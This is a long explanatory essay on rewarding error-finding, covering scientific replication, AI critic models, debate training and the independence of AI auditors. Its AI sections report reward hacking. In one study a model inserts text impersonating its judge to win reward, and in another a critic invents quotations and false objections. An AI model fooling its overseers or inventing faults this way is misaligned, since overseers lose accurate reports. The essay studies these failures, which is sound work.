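*The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (2015), by Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg, surveyed 281 published scientists about an imagined finding that had failed to replicate. The scientists overestimated how much the failure would harm a reputation, and they thought better of an author who admitted being wrong than of one who did not. People may be more forgiving in a questionnaire than on a hiring committee, but the result is consistent with the citation studies.

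So authors probably do fear admitting errors more than they need to, but many would have a reason to stay silent even if they judged the penalty correctly. *Self-correction in science* (2022) finds that retraction cuts a paper's own citations to less than half. Suppose a faulty paper receives 20 citations a year and its author's earlier papers receive 100. An author who retracts the paper voluntarily loses about 10 citations a year. If someone else exposes the fault, the author also loses about 7 from the earlier papers, for a total of about 17. On citations alone, staying silent is worse only if the chance of exposure is above 10 ÷ 17, or about 59%. Journals retract at most a few papers in every thousand, so few authors face a chance that high.

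A university could give authors more reason to correct known errors by penalizing those who stay silent. In *Class uncorrected errors as misconduct*, Kamoun and a colleague proposed that institutions treat failure to correct a known mistake as scientific misconduct, as their own institute already did. This policy might persuade an author who has received a clear error report, but it would do little about errors that only the author has noticed, and it could discourage authors from rechecking their old work. The university would also need someone to decide disputed cases.

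The other approach is to reward honesty. Retraction Watch, which reports on retractions, offers the $2,500 Ctrl-Z Award to scientists who discover substantial errors in their published work and take meaningful steps to correct them. Authors are unlikely to count on winning it, and one publisher said it would charge four times as much to withdraw a paper. The award may be mainly useful as something a scientist can put on a CV in place of the lost publication.

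### Publishing the check whatever it finds

A checker's career would benefit more if publication did not depend on the result. Registered Reports guarantee publication for new replications because journals accept them before anyone knows the results. *Royal Society Open Science* also considers finished replications and hides the results from reviewers until they have judged the methods.

Journals that accept papers in this way seem to publish more negative results. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Part of the gap could be because researchers choose the format for riskier ideas or for replications of findings they already doubt.

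Acceptance in advance works better for new experiments than for error-hunting, because a checker like Herndon usually doesn't know what there is to report until the work is almost done. The Institute for Replication, founded by the economist Abel Brodeur, guarantees publication another way. At one-day events called Replication Games, small teams take a recent article, rerun its code and test whether reasonable changes to the analysis alter the result. The institute offers everyone who completes a check co-authorship of a joint paper, whether or not they found a fault.

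In *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (2024), Brodeur and colleagues reported on teams' attempts to reproduce 110 economics and political science articles. More than 85% were fully reproducible from the original data and code, but about a quarter contained coding errors, not counting trivial problems such as missing software packages. An article can be reproducible and still contain errors, because a faulty script gives the same wrong number every time it runs. When the teams varied the analysis, about 70% of the originally significant results remained significant and in the same direction.

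ERROR pays its reviewers and had published four reviews by July 2025. The institute rewarded its teams mainly with credit and had covered 110 articles a year earlier. The institute's task was also much easier, so this difference does not show that researchers prefer credit to cash. The institute chose journals that require authors to post data and code, so its teams did not need the authors' consent, and much of the work fitted into a day. ERROR now plans its own journal, which would let its reviewers earn both money and credit.

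A joint paper with hundreds of authors gives each one little credit, and it does not correct any of the articles it covers. Someone still has to write to each journal about each coding error. Even a published failed replication may have little effect without a retraction. *Self-correction in science* notes that failed replications seem to reduce a paper's citations only slightly, if at all.

### What the NIH has decided

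Large research funders could pay for far more checks than any journal or charity. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with an annual budget of about $47 billion, announced a programme for this in 2026. *If Most Research Publications are Just Wrong, is that a Disaster?* (Taubes, 2026) quotes a January interview in which the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, promised grants for replication, a journal to publish the results and new measures of good scientific behaviour. He argued that NIH grants would bring replicators respect, because scientists already treat a grant as a sign of success.

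The plan has changed since then. NIH's *R3PEATS* (2026), a proposal presented to its advisory council in May, set out a budget of $161.71 million over five years. Almost half, $74.4 million, was for four centres that would repeat important studies chosen with advice from outside experts. The centres would agree in advance what counted as success or failure. Another $40.25 million would pay for partnerships with publishers, universities and others to test new incentives, such as promotion rules that give researchers credit for replications.

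By September the budget had risen to $174 million but no longer included the replication centres. Aaron Brown, a critic of the change, lists the new allocations in Reason magazine: $45 million for "multi-team triangulation", $44.75 million for "network and community", $42.4 million for "grassroots rigor projects", $38.25 million for awards to promising researchers, and the rest for staff and workshops. None of it is specifically for replicating published findings. Members of the advisory council had worried that a small group would choose which studies to repeat, and that replications might reopen established science. Brown points out that many council members receive NIH grants themselves, and concludes that scientists vetoed checks on their own work.

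Brown's headline that the plan "will not check anything" probably goes too far. Triangulation usually means testing one idea by several methods. The May proposal defined reproducibility similarly, as independent researchers reaching consistent results through multiple methods rather than by rerunning the original analysis. Such work can show that an idea is wrong, but it is less likely to reveal a coding error or a duplicated image in a particular paper, so it gives a journal less reason to correct anything.

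The NIH also rewards checking in smaller ways. A separate notice, *Enhancing Scientific Rigor, Transparency and Replicability*, invites researchers to propose replication studies that would help explain why results vary. In July the agency awarded Replication Prizes, including $5,000 to Scott Handley for identifying a well-known study of Crohn's disease that needed follow-up. A team with members at Washington University in St. Louis won $50,000 for software that uses AI to turn a clinical question into an analysis of patient records. According to WashU (2026), the team used it to replicate findings from 20 published studies, in 3 to 15 minutes each. At that speed, one laboratory could check more papers in a week than ERROR planned to check in four years, and journals would have to handle any errors it reported.

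## Can an AI system be trained to find errors by rewarding it for them?

AI systems can check work much faster than people, and their developers decide what to reward them for. Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn to produce text from a very large number of examples. Developers often improve them by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to a question, a person or program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A critic is a language model trained to read an answer and report its faults.

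The score works much like a bounty, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores well. This can include tricks the developers never intended, which AI researchers call reward hacking. Developers therefore need a reliable way to tell real errors from invented ones. They can ask people to rate the critic's reports, compare the reports with errors they planted, or run a test if the answer is computer code.

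### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained an early critic for computer code from a model in the GPT-4 family. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. To keep the bugs hard to find, OpenAI asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three tries.

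The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. They judged whether each critique mentioned the planted bug, left out other serious problems, or included invented bugs or trivial complaints, and gave it an overall score. The team trained a second model to predict the overall score and used its predictions to reward CriticGPT. Planting bugs made the ratings more consistent, because raters knew of at least one real fault to look for. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in the team's automated tests.

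CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in more than 80% of comparisons on planted bugs and in 63% on bugs ChatGPT had made itself. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors caught fewer bugs mainly because they made fewer comments, and acknowledge that some people could have outperformed the models.

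Contractors working alone also raised far fewer false alarms than CriticGPT. When they edited CriticGPT's critiques, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms, though still more than contractors working without it.

In another test, the team ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, most of them without code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, reviewers who saw its critique substantially lowered the answer's rating 24% of the time. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. If it criticised half of the answers, for example, reviewers would have substantially lowered the ratings of 12% of the total. Some reviewers may also have believed a false criticism.

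### Why a critic invents errors

Suppose a critic earns one point for each planted error it reports and loses nothing for a false alarm, so another report can raise its score but never lower it. If it reports twenty suspicions that are each 5% likely to be right, it will on average earn one point and raise 19 false alarms. If it instead loses a quarter of a point for each false alarm, reporting a suspicion raises its expected score only when the suspicion is more than 20% likely to be right. If it loses a full point, that threshold rises to 50%.

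CriticGPT's raters penalised false alarms in their overall scores, but versions that caught more real bugs still invented more. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance after training by generating 28 candidate critiques of each answer and choosing the one with the highest predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, which contained more real bugs and more imaginary ones. They did not know which setting was best, because finding out would have meant training a separate ChatGPT with each one.

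OpenAI's later code reviewer, built into its Codex programming tools, puts fewer false alarms ahead of more catches. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, say that programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want it to report the findings that maximise:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

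Suppose a real bug would take up 60 minutes of a programmer's time later if nobody reported it, checking a report takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A report is then worth making if it is more than 37.5% likely to be right. The threshold rises to about 86% for a small bug that would take up only 15 minutes, and falls to about 3% for a security flaw that would take up 1,000. A critic should therefore report a possible serious error even when it is unlikely to be real, but report a minor one only when it is very likely to be real.

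When a critic's scores help train a model that writes code, Trębacz and colleagues switch to settings that favor catching as many mistakes as possible, because no programmer has to read the false alarms. But a model trained to satisfy an oversensitive critic may learn to write overcautious code.

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This is weaker evidence than a rate of confirmed errors, because a programmer may accept a harmless suggestion or ignore a real bug, and nobody counted the bugs the reviewer missed.

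A model can also learn to invent bugs without being rewarded for reporting them. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair faulty programs and rewarded them whenever the repaired program passed its tests. They then asked the models to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct. The table shows how often three Qwen models left a correct program unchanged.

| Model | Before training | Rewarded for passing tests | Also rewarded for precise repairs |
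|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.6% | 19.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.6% | 30.7% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.1% | 26.9% | 45.8% |

Every program in the training set contained a bug, so a model never gained by leaving a program unchanged. It also was not penalised for rewriting correct lines, as long as the program passed its tests. For the last column, Zhan and colleagues added a reward based on how many of the faults a model repaired and how many of the lines it edited needed changing, which they determined by testing each part of a repair separately. The models then passed about as many tests as before with much smaller edits. Simply penalising long edits worked less well for the two smaller models, which repaired fewer programs.

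Even with the better reward, the models changed about half of the correct programs. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model released in 2026, left 48.0% unchanged, no better than the smallest of these models. A request to fix a program implies that something is wrong with it, which may explain some of these edits. Most of the edits did no harm. After the improved training, the largest Qwen model broke 11.1% of the correct programs.

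A critic trained mostly on faulty work may raise mostly false alarms when it reviews mostly sound work. Suppose it finds 60% of errors and raises a false alarm on 30% of sound items. In a training set of 100 programs, 90 of them faulty, it would make 54 correct reports and 3 false ones. In a set of 100 papers, 10 of them faulty, it would make 6 correct reports and 27 false ones. Planting errors gives a critic more faults to learn from, but developers also need to test it at the error rate expected in use.

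### Checking the critic's reasons

An AI critic can judge work correctly but invent the errors it reports. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, faced this problem when it trained a critic for mathematical proofs. Experts scored each proof 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The critic listed problems and gave its own score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts', so it could get the full reward for scoring a flawed proof correctly even if the flaw it described did not exist.

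Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a second model to check whether the problems the critic reported were real and justified its score, and multiplied the critic's reward by this model's rating. A critic that gives a proof the correct score of 0.5 because of an imaginary gap would have earned a reward of 1 without this change, but earns nothing if the second model rates its reasons at 0.

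This is a kind of backcheck, and as in Gujarat, it reduces the reward for a plausible but false report. The average rating of the critic's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. But the ratings came from the second model, and the critic had been trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the gain could come from learning what that model rates highly. Shao and colleagues had trained the second model on experts' judgements, and they argue that checking a reported problem is easier than finding one.

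Rewards for finding errors are more reliable when developers can run the answer. *ExecuCritic* (2026) bases a code critic's reward on what happens when the program runs, and reports no reward hacking. The method requires a test for every training problem, which is hard to provide for written explanations. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026), researchers trained one small critic on answers about tables in which a program had inserted errors using fixed rules. Such errors are easy to produce, but a critic may learn the rules instead of how to read the table.

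### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a form of training called debate, in which two models argue before a judge and one gains what the other loses. In a version now common in experiments, one model answers a question, a critic attacks the answer, and the judge decides whether the answer is right. If the judge awards the model that answered 0.75 of a point, the critic gets 0.25. The critic therefore gains by exposing an error, like the advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's theory.

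Debate is meant to let a weak judge supervise stronger models. Suppose an answer depends on 100 steps, one of them wrong, and the judge has time to check only one. A judge that picks a step at random has a 1% chance of finding the mistake. A critic that has found the mistake can point the judge to it. If critics usually do this, training will favour models that give correct answers, because wrong answers will lose the debate.

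The argument depends on a critic that can find the mistake and a judge that can check it once someone points to it. The judge must also be able to reject false objections to a sound answer, or the critic will earn just as much reward by making them. A dishonest author may also produce an argument so tangled that even a capable critic cannot say which step is wrong. Theorists call this the obfuscated-arguments problem and have designed rules of debate to limit it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a new set of rules with worst-case guarantees, but a real model may not debate as well as the theory assumes.

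Early experiments found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but helped less when the judge could see everything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the second situation on programming problems and logic puzzles, without training the models to debate. It compared a defence by the solution's author alone with a debate between the author and a critic who was free to agree.

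Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs of models, including Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash. In those three, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than without debate, and rejected right ones about as often. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. A single critique produced almost all the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

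The most direct test of debate as a reward comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Both models date from 2025. The team knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

When trained without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that score and the peak without a critic. The stable accuracy matters more than the extra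 two points, because developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training before accuracy falls.

However, training did not make the critic honest. The team told it to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it only when the judge ruled against the author. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. When the team limited the judge's ability to reason, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the author had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the author reply made the weakened judge more reliable.

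In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing long attacks, which the judge favoured. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but also left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. They also tried rewarding a critic using the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn to persuade the judge of the truth. So a critic may be able to find errors but have trouble convincing a judge of them.

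A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026 also produced more accurate authors, but its critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton's team points out that Wells's group used easier problems, most of which its model could already solve, and thinks this led the group to weaken the model by limiting how long it could reason. The two experiments also used different models and training methods, so it is unclear why their results differed.

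Results also depend on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) draws on five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with AI judges. In one comparison, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as a judge from about 85% to 90%. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.068).

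### Does a critic share the author's mistakes?

Extra referees add less when they all notice the same faults, and a critic likewise adds little if it tends to miss the same errors as the author. This can happen when a model checks its own work, or the work of a model trained on similar material.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic and factual questions. They measured how much accuracy would improve if a model kept trying until a checker accepted its answer. If a model is right 60% of the time, and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger when the checker was another model in the same family, and largest when it was from a different family. Stronger models were also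 more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from other models in their family.

Besides shared blind spots, another reason is that many newer models already check their work as they write, which leaves fewer errors for the same model to find on a second look. Lu and colleagues found signs of such checking in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models, but only 1–2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models.

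A critic can be useful even when it comes from the same model, or line of models, as the author. In Kenton's experiment, one model played both roles, and its criticism kept training from going wrong. When DeepSeek's proof writer was asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the company's separately trained critic easily found flaws. The writer and critic came from the same line of models, so the writer's failure was partly due to what each had learned to do.

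OpenAI also uses the same underlying model to write and review code. Authors acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by Codex, and on 53% of its comments on human changes. The gap could reflect shared blind spots, or Codex may make different kinds of mistakes than humans do. Trębacz and colleagues see no sign so far that the reviewer is becoming less effective, but they cannot directly measure whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks.

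### From code to research papers

The success rates of code and proof critics are not a guide to how well a critic would do on published research. CriticGPT read short pieces of code, and DeepSeek's critic read proofs that contained everything it needed. A critic that sees only the text of an economics paper could not find a spreadsheet formula that stops at row 44, and neither could a referee. OpenAI found that its reviewer caught more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms once it could read the whole code base and run programs. A critic of research would probably need similar access to data and code, which authors are often slow to provide.

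An AI reviewer would also need the right examples to learn from. Some developers train AI reviewers to predict referees' scores or imitate their reports. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) objects that a referee's score does not record whether a paper is true. The *BMJ* reviewers missed most of the planted errors, so an AI that imitated them perfectly would miss most errors too.

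You and colleagues want AI to carry out checks whose results people can inspect. In their model, reviewers properly check a share q of papers and judge the rest by appearances. The correlation between a paper's score and its true value is then

1 ÷ √(1 + (1 − q)² × r)

where r compares the variation caused by misleading appearances with the variation in true value. If the two are equal (r = 1), raising q from 25% to 50% raises the correlation from 0.80 to 0.89. An AI tool that only predicts scores leaves q unchanged. Authors can also learn to satisfy a superficial tool. You and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2024, where an AI assistant helped authors comply with a checklist but could be fooled by made-up justifications.

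In *Theorist Toolbox*, the economist Moran Koren (2026) tried an AI critic on unfinished research. Koren used Claude Opus 4.8 to design incentives against grade inflation and told a second model, OpenAI's gpt-5.5, to refute Claude's claims. The second model found three false claims. The first was that one method of adjusting grades would leave students with no incentive to choose easier courses in any sample, but a small counterexample showed that this held only on average. The second was that a scheme of payments to instructors would pay for itself, which gpt-5.5 proved impossible. The third was that an estimate needed a special calculation to have a certain property, but the ordinary calculation already gave it that property.

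All three claims had looked plausible, and Koren thinks a single confident pass would have presented them as theorems. But many of the second model's other objections were false alarms, such as treating a standard convention as a mistake. Koren alone decided which objections were sound and did not tally the rest. Koren stresses that one worked example can show that such a critic catches real errors, but not how often. Koren also stresses that the draft's mathematics remains unverified.

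Koren also ran two other versions of the project that used Claude without this pairing as the main method. One of them, a single pass with no outside check, produced the most polished text but had the least verification. Two versions independently arrived at much the same formula. Koren gives this limited weight as a replication because the same Claude model produced both, and suggests repeating the derivation with a different model.

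## How could AI evaluation reward the people who find failures?

AI developers do most of the testing of their own models. Before a release, they check whether the model makes factual errors, helps with serious crimes such as making biological weapons, or ignores its instructions. They also invite a few outside organisations to test the most advanced models. These evaluators need the developer's permission to see anything that an ordinary customer can't. So even without cutting an evaluator's fee, a developer can punish it for an unwelcome report by not inviting it back.

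*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveys these arrangements as of the end of 2025. Its more than 40 authors include staff of the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so much of it is a first-hand account, though from people whose organisations could gain work if auditing grew. It reports that developers take part voluntarily and negotiate a separate, confidential contract with each evaluator. The contract sets what the evaluator may test, see and publish, and the public rarely learns the terms. Evaluators usually get a few weeks at most, and often only days. Developers often refuse to promise that they won't train later models on the evaluator's questions.

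Brundage and colleagues think that evaluators may avoid or soften damaging findings to protect their access to future models. They describe a pressure on evaluators, not proven misconduct. Confidential contracts would make an actual case hard to prove.

The research institute Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with money from OpenAI. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, acknowledged that their agreement had kept Epoch from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

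METR avoids part of the problem by refusing money from AI companies. It relies mainly on donations, and doesn't accept them from employees of the leading developers. However, it makes heavy use of free access to the companies' models, and has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, repeats METR's statement that this work had been informal and that it did not yet have formal arrangements guaranteeing access.

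Apollo Research, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) for fair pay for evaluators, alongside a policy on conflicts of interest. Apollo has a point, since donors may not be willing to fund a thorough audit of every advanced model. But any evaluator can lose its access to models, and a paid one can also lose its fee.

### Testing without an invitation

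A researcher can also open an ordinary account and test a released model without asking the company. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of this work. To learn whether a model will explain how to make a weapon, a researcher has to ask it, which is also what a criminal would do. The company can then close the account without giving a reason, or even sue.

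Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist investigating what he called its "visual plagiarism problem". Suspended users could lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and bans on their credit cards and email addresses made it hard to start again. Longpre and colleagues kept most of the other cases anonymous, so readers can't judge whether those suspensions were reasonable.

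They also describe researchers who chose milder tests because they were unsure how companies would react. Some tested only text when images might have revealed something worse. A count of suspended accounts would miss this effect. The evidence comes from informal conversations among people who still did such research, so it leaves out anyone who had given up.

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies offer two safe harbours to people who look for and report flaws in good faith. The legal one is a promise not to sue them, and the technical one is a promise not to suspend their accounts. If a company suspended an account by mistake, the researcher could appeal through a transparent process. In return, researchers would test only the systems covered, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and usually keep them confidential for 90 days.

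Several companies already had safe harbours in 2024, but these mostly covered conventional security flaws such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which let each company rule on complaints about its own product. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope unclear.

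A company might reasonably worry that criminals would call themselves researchers. Under the proposal, protection would depend on what people did, and anyone who broke the rules would lose it. Universities or other trusted bodies could also vet researchers in advance. But a company can waive only its own claims. It cannot protect a researcher from prosecution, and in some countries making an image generator produce certain pictures may be a crime, whatever the purpose.

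Longpre and a larger group returned to the subject in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which deals with what happens after someone finds a flaw. They propose a standard report form, disclosure programmes that cover far more than security, and a central body to pass reports to every company affected. This body would help because the same trick often works on models from several developers. Today a researcher who finds such a trick must either contact each company under its own rules or tell only one and leave the others exposed.

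### Who would choose the auditor?

A safe harbour removes a penalty for testing but doesn't give anyone a reason to test. By late 2026, companies and governments had also promised or required more formal audits, mostly on terms that let developers hire their own auditors.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Anthropic committed to admitting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators inside a company could see far more than they do now, but the developer still decides whom to admit under a voluntary pledge and can later change its mind. Who pays would depend partly on which evaluators it invites, since METR would refuse a fee.

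Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that from 2028 each large developer of advanced AI must retain an independent auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, the fee may not depend on the results, and the auditor and developer may have no other financial interest in each other. The auditor must also see unredacted versions of the safety documents that the developer publishes, although the developer can impose its own confidentiality rules, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes.

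The rule on fees prevents a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report. It also seems to prohibit a bounty for finding violations, and perhaps a bonus for accuracy like the one in the Gujarat experiment. A developer can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again the next year, as factories in Gujarat could.

The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own published safety framework, so a developer that made vague promises will find the audit easier to pass than one that made precise ones. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York passed a similar requirement, then quietly dropped it after months of negotiations that the industry strongly influenced.

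California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would create a state register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. A register could help customers and regulators identify auditors who approve everything. But the state would not choose or pay a company's auditor, so a developer could still hire the most lenient one on the register.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported it as an agreement to "self-police". Nobody can enforce it in court, so each company can still choose and pay its own auditor.

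### When the test itself is wrong

Evaluators also make mistakes. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a method of marking the answers, and developers use benchmark scores to compare and advertise models. If the marking is wrong, every model tested on the benchmark gets a misleading score.

SWE-bench Verified measures how well models repair faults in real software, using automatic tests to check each repair. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that rejected correct repairs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The rate for the other 362 problems could be much lower, because faulty tests are one reason models fail.

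Mathematics problems written by experts have also contained errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict and lowered scores. Other tests may be too lenient and accept repairs that don't work. These tests raise scores and make problems look easy, so an audit that starts from failures will find few of them.

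Auditing only a model's failures can turn a benchmark score that is too low into one that is too high. Suppose a model can solve 70% of 500 problems. On 50 problems the tests reject every answer, and on another 50 they accept every answer. The model passes 280 of the 400 sound problems, none of the first 50 and all of the second 50, so it scores 66%, which is four points too low. An auditor who looks only at failures then repairs the tests for the first 50 problems, and the model passes 35 of them. Its score rises to 73%, which is three points too high.

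Developers have a commercial reason to prefer this kind of audit, but the SWE-bench case doesn't show that OpenAI acted on it. OpenAI also reported that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores, and argued that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability. Developers may also have an innocent reason to begin with failures, because a strong model's failure is more surprising than a pass.

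The developer's preference reverses when a high score would be bad news. If a benchmark measures whether a model can help someone make a weapon, a test that rejects correct answers makes the model look safer. The developer then has little reason to investigate the failures.

Drawing a random sample would avoid both issues. If OpenAI had drawn its 138 problems at random, the sample would probably have included about 38 that models often failed and 100 others. OpenAI would have found fewer overly strict tests for the same effort, but it could have estimated how common each kind of fault was.

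Outsiders can do little to find out whether a model has seen the test questions before. Rege suggests searching for them in an index of the training data, which works only if the developer has published that data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes another approach, taken by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is independent evaluation on blind test data (questions that the developers have not seen).

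Keeping a benchmark's questions secret prevents developers from training on them, but readers then can't check the answers. The benchmark's owner could compromise by publishing a random fifth of the questions each year and offering a bounty for errors in them. If readers found errors in a tenth of the published questions, roughly a tenth of the secret ones would probably have errors too, and the owner could pay for a closer check. The owner would need to write new questions every year, because developers could train on the published ones.

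### Drawing lots for the evaluator

The Gujarat reform suggests that a developer should neither choose nor pay its evaluator. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes paying AI evaluators from a central pool. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million by the paper's estimate. An independent non-profit would manage the pool, select and pay the evaluators, rotate them between companies, and give them a protected way to report interference.

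The pool does not yet exist, and because it would be voluntary, a company that disliked the fund's choice of evaluator could stop contributing or refuse to give the evaluator access. Koivula and Tlaie want sanctions against companies that retaliate, but a fund that depends on those companies for income may hesitate to impose them.

Choosing evaluators by lot would also be harder than it was in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms could measure the same pollutants. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluation of advanced AI. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20. Evaluators also specialise, with Apollo working mainly on deception and SecureBio on biological risks. A lottery among all evaluators could assign biologists to investigate deception, and limiting it to specialists might leave only one or two candidates.

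*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026, proposes a neutral body to accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Accreditation could eventually enlarge the list of evaluators. But even hundreds of evaluators would have only a handful of companies to evaluate, and many would hope to work for one of them later. Brundage and colleagues therefore also recommend a waiting period before people can move between auditors and developers in either direction.

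Governments could pay for evaluations instead. Under a US executive order, agencies test the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The National Security Agency helps set the tests and makes the final decision on which models meet the threshold. Another memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres carry out these tests, because developers don't control the centres' income. It suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, for 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first.

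On those figures, each evaluation would cost about $0.7 million to $3.3 million once the programme was running. The memo's figures are a starting point rather than a firm estimate, but they are far above what the government now spends. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, puts the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US agency that tests advanced models, at $15 million and considers it too small for systematic work. The research centres' reports to the government would also be classified, so the public would learn little from them.

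Insurers might be better placed to pay. An insurer that covers AI accidents loses money if an audit is too lenient, and loses customers to competitors if it overstates the risk. But Koivula and Tlaie point out that AI accidents are hard to insure because they could affect many customers around the world at once. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, levies and public funds as possible funding sources but recommend none of them yet, because there is little evidence on how well each would work.

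Competitors have also tested each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for safety in 2025. A rival has the skill to find faults and something to gain from publishing them, like an advocate in Dewatripont and Tirole's theory. But each company also knows that the other will soon report on its models, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism.

### Paying for a confirmed failure

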